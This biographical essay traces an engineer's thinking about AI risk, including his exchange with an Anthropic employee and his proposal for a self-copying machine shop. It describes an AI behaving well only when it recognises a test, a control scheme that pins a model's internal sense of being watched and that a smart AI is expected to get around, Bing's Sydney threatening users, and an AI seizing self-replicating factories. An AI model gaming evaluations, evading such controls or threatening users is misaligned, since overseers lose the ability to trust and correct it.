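### Yudkowsky's plan and the 2003 conclusion

Feynman told Shapira that Eliezer Yudkowsky appeared in the 1990s on a mailing list that Feynman already belonged to. Feynman assumed Yudkowsky was a graduate student and later learned that he was a teenager. Feynman did not name the list, but it was probably the one run by the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for technology that would extend human abilities. He writes in his LessWrong profile that he discovered the group around 1992. Yudkowsky (1996) mentioned subscribing to the Extropians' list in *Nanotechnology*, a message of 28 November, when he was 17.

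The list's archives are little help with its first years. In June 1999, Yudkowsky quoted another member, who had written that it was once a private list for paying members and that nobody had archived its early days. Yudkowsky was appalled at the loss of what he took to be five years of posts. Anything Feynman wrote there in the early 1990s is probably lost too.

The plan that Feynman discussed with Yudkowsky by phone in 2001 was probably to build what Yudkowsky called a seed AI, a program that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The program would repeatedly redesign itself to be more intelligent, using each gain in intelligence to make the next redesign, until it reached the limits of its hardware or could invent nanotechnology. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), published that June, described how to design such an AI to be benevolent. Feynman did not tell Shapira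 which design they discussed, so the link to seed AI is inferred from the dates. Feynman now considers it fortunate that he declined.

He and others on the list kept thinking of new ways an AI might go wrong and resolving to avoid each one, until there were too many dangers to rule out one at a time. By around 2003 he had concluded that AI could end in disaster. He has also written that he knew of the danger from the turn of the century, and that in about 2002 he predicted that an AI could behave well in tests only because it recognised them as tests. These dates are all recollections from two decades later, but they fit a view that formed over several years. He kept working on AI because he thought the dangerous kind was a long way off.

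### Sydney

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft gave its first users access to a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in AI chatbot. The chatbot's internal code name was Sydney, and it sometimes called itself that. Within days, users were publishing conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, reported on 16 February that it had declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

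Feynman thought that Sydney was really trying to do bad things and failed only because it was incompetent. In AI safety terms, it was misaligned, meaning it pursued ends its makers did not intend. He reasoned that a slightly more intelligent system with the same faults would be dangerous, so he could no longer treat the danger as distant. In an October 2024 LessWrong comment, he dated Sydney's appearance to 2022, a year before its public launch.

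He kept his job. He told his employers that he was happy to keep working on large-scale business data processing, the company's main business, but not on the parts that involved AI, and they agreed. He also tried to talk his friends out of AI work. He told Shapira in 2025 that he put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 43 percent.

He kept thinking about how to control AI. Around 2023, by his account, he devised a scheme that relied on the behaviour he had predicted in 2002. An engineer would run a model on tasks with and without watching it, and compare the patterns of activity inside the model. The difference should show how the model represents being watched. The engineer would then fix that pattern permanently at a high level, so that the model always behaved as if it were being watched. Feynman expects this to fail with a sufficiently intelligent AI, which would realise that it had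 a false belief and find a way around it.

### The exchange with Drake Thomas

In October 2024, Feynman gave his reasons for stopping in a reply to Drake Thomas, who works on AI capabilities at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Thomas had offered to talk with anyone deciding whether to take a job that makes frontier AI more capable. Feynman said he had already decided and had given up such work. Thomas answered that he had also mostly settled the question before joining Anthropic, and was now watching for evidence that might change his mind.

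Feynman recognised this as the position he had held for some twenty years after first looking at the question. He wrote that they were thinking along similar lines, but that he had decided to stop earlier. He conceded that Thomas, who worked inside a major laboratory, was better placed to notice when the risks began to outweigh the benefits. Feynman had followed events from Boston, where he worked at a company that used AI as one tool among several. He also admitted that in hindsight he could safely have continued for two more years. By his own dating of Sydney, that would have been until about the time he was writing. In another comment he wrote that he thought the models of the time were still safe because they could not carry out long tasks in the real world, though he did not expect this limitation to last.

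Thomas believes that his work at Anthropic probably lowers the overall risk of a catastrophe. He weighs several considerations rather than relying on a single argument, including the safety research that more powerful models make possible, the risk that Anthropic's methods leak to other laboratories, and the effect on competition among American companies. Rivalry with China accounts for less than a tenth of his reasoning, though he would have to rethink a good deal if China were pressing for an enforceable worldwide pause. He says he wants the virtue of Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project when his reason for joining no longer held. He concedes that he has spent much less time looking at alternatives since accepting the job, perhaps too little.

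Both men accept that a person can reasonably work on AI for a while and should stop when the evidence changes. Feynman took the behaviour of one product as sufficient evidence. Thomas weighs what his employer does with its models and how its competitors respond, so one badly behaved chatbot from another company would not settle the question for him. Feynman's employer was not building frontier models, so his withdrawal can have had little effect on the danger, and he gave up little because he kept his job. Thomas's work could do much more harm or good, depending on whether he is right about its overall effect.

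### His present job

The latest dated evidence of Feynman's job is his 2025 interview with Shapira, in which he spoke in the present tense of business data processing as "our business", without naming the company. In an undated LessWrong comment, he wrote that his employer had developed its own programming language and sold it for over twenty years, and that he had spent many of those years in the group developing it. He had worked on several other languages before that. The description fits Ab Initio, which owns his ten data-processing patents, and he was probably still there when he wrote the comment.

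He still uses AI. In a comment written after the exchange with Thomas, he described timing himself on three computer-vision programming tasks, each an hour or two long, first by hand and then with an AI model's help. The model roughly doubled his speed, although he had to rewrite some of its code. Computer vision is usually counted as AI, so either he wrote these programs outside his job or he made exceptions to his withdrawal from AI work.

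### A machine shop that copies itself

In August 2024, about eighteen months after Sydney, Feynman proposed a machine he called an Autofac, after a 1955 story by Philip K. Dick, in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (Feynman, 2024). He had wanted to build something like it since he was 17. As a boy he had read an old *Scientific American* article about a factory boat that would make copies of itself from materials in seawater. At MIT he imagined sending a self-reproducing factory to the asteroid belt, then put the idea aside for a few decades to work on supercomputers, robots and AI. When he returned to the boat idea a few years ago, he could not get enough energy from a windmill on the deck, so he kept only the machine shop below.

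An Autofac would be a metal shed, one metre in each direction and weighing about 50 kilograms. It would contain a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall, a computer-controlled mill and lathe, a grinder, an oven for hardening steel, and equipment for drawing wire, rolling sheet metal and winding motors. Its owner would put in 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts. The Autofac would build an empty shed against its own back door and fill it with new machines over about a month. Between copies, it could earn money by making metal parts to order.

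Feynman thought the project had only just become feasible because it needed software as intelligent as a machinist. He proposed a vision-language model, an AI that handles both images and text, running in a distant data centre. Such models were poor at arithmetic, long-term planning and precise movement, so he gave those jobs to ordinary software. A calculator would do the sums. A planning program would keep the list of several thousand tasks, and the model would only have to choose the next one, attempt it, and add a new task if something went wrong. Existing manufacturing software would turn the design of each part into movements of the cutting tools. The model would clamp the parts in place, watch for trouble and ask a person when it was stuck. It would learn from metalworking books, videos of machinists at work, and people operating an Autofac by remote control.

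### Why a small shop grows faster

To estimate how long a copy would take, Feynman started with the price of the machines in an ordinary shop. He subtracted the cost of the steel and treated the rest as wages, which came to about a year's work for one machinist. A professional machinist agreed with this estimate, though Feynman called that weak evidence. A robot that never rests works four times as many hours as a machinist, but he assumed it would be clumsy and take twice as long on each job. A full-size robot shop would therefore need half a year, or roughly 25 weeks, to make a copy.

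He then shrank everything to a fifth of its size. A cutter moving at one centimetre a second takes 50 seconds to travel along a 50-centimetre part, but only 10 seconds along a 10-centimetre part. Each cut is proportionally shallower, so the number of cuts stays the same and the job takes a fifth of the time. Volume and weight fall by a factor of 125 (5 × 5 × 5). A shop that occupies 125 cubic metres, weighs 6,250 kilograms and copies itself in 25 weeks would shrink to one cubic metre and 50 kilograms, and copy itself in five weeks. Motors and ovens do not shrink as well, but he judged the difference tolerable. Anything much smaller would need watchmakers' techniques.

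If every shop keeps copying itself, the number doubles with each round of copying, so after t weeks there are 2^(t/5) small shops or 2^(t/25) large ones. In a year, the small shops double ten times, to 1,024, and the large ones double twice, to four. Feynman rounds the first figure to 1,000 and multiplies by 1,000 for each further year.

| Years | Autofacs | Total weight (tonnes) | Full-size shops | Total weight (tonnes) |
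|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 4 | 25 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 16 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000,000,000 | 50,000,000 | 64 | 400 |

The small machines start at 1/125 of the large ones' weight but overtake them after about 44 weeks. Wear hardly slows this growth, because Feynman expected an Autofac to make at least seven copies before it wore out, and retiring each one after its seventh copy lowers the growth factor per five-week round only from 2 to about 1.99. An Autofac can also build a somewhat larger one, so the quickest way to get big machines is to multiply at the smallest size and scale up at the end.

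Feynman wanted to put the first one on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, which has barren rock, constant wind and few people. After a year the machines would begin building windmills and a steel mill. After three years there would be a billion of them, with about a third of the world's industrial capacity, and they could be used for jobs such as taking carbon out of the atmosphere.

The power supply is a weak point. Each Autofac uses 3 kilowatts continuously, so a billion would need 3 terawatts, not far short of the world's present electricity output. That is 7.5 watts per square metre over the 400,000 square kilometres Feynman set aside, well above what large wind farms usually yield. He also thought a windmill's power rises with the fifth power of its height, which would favour a few giant ones. A commenter corrected this. The area swept by the blades grows with the square of the height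 and the wind is only slightly faster higher up, so the exponent is about 2.4. Doubling the height therefore multiplies the power by about five, not 32.

### Objections from people who knew metalworking

The most experienced critic had worked at a company that had been trying to fully automate its production for more than a decade. Its robotic cells often ran for six hours or more without help, but people still had to change worn cutting tips and clear away tangles of steel shavings. Two of its robots had broken down because badly routed wires flexed too much. He estimated that even a system able to make almost any metal part would take 100 to 1,000 years of work by first-rate engineers.

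Feynman replied that robot arms could do the manual jobs and that programmers would have to fix each software fault only once for all the Autofacs. But he saw that if the number of machines doubles every five weeks and each still needs a person now and then, the demand for people doubles too. The rate at which each machine has new problems must therefore fall faster than the number of machines rises, which he called "a hope and only a hope". This is the most serious gap in the plan, because unless the rate falls that fast, the growth stops however good the machine tools are.

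Other critics asked about materials. Feynman had said little about cutting tools, which wear out and are a major expense. He answered that before modern carbide tips, machinists cut steel with steel. They shaped a tool while it was soft, hardened it with heat, and could soften and resharpen it when it wore down. A critic pointed out that this high-speed steel contains uncommon metals too. Feynman was less sure about alloys. He thought three might be nearly enough and named a neodymium alloy for motor cores, but another commenter told him that it is used for permanent magnets and that motor cores need thin, insulated plates of electrical steel. He had a better answer when someone asked whether each generation would be less precise than the last. He said that between about 1750 and 1840, toolmakers worked out how to make accurate tools with less accurate ones.

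The parts that an Autofac cannot make are a larger obstacle. Feynman scaled down the material used by the whole US economy and estimated that the machine's supplies would be 92 percent steel, 6 percent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 percent everything else, including the electronics. That last share is only about a kilogram per machine, but a billion machines would need a million tonnes, half of it in the final five weeks. The 2 percent also contains most of the value and the difficulty. One critic thought that such a machine had been technically possible for decades, at least under remote control, but could not compete with ordinary industry. Manufacturers use carbide and plastic because they are cheaper, so a design that avoids them is at a disadvantage.

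Feynman replied that he had not chosen the simplifications to save money. He argued that the machine's products must be worth more than its supplies, but that beyond this only the speed of copying matters, because a fast, inefficient machine soon outnumbers a slow, efficient one. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that the outside economy can supply chips and motor controllers at a rate that also doubles every five weeks.

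If the Autofac worked, it would hugely expand industry using software no more intelligent than a machinist. It would also give any AI that gained control of it factories that could grow without human labour. He plainly saw this danger, since the last item on his list of uses for a billion Autofacs is to hand them over to AI, and he joked that nothing could possibly go wrong. He told critics that the project would take many years, that humanoid robots in existing factories might well achieve the same result first, and that he would leave starting the company to someone else.
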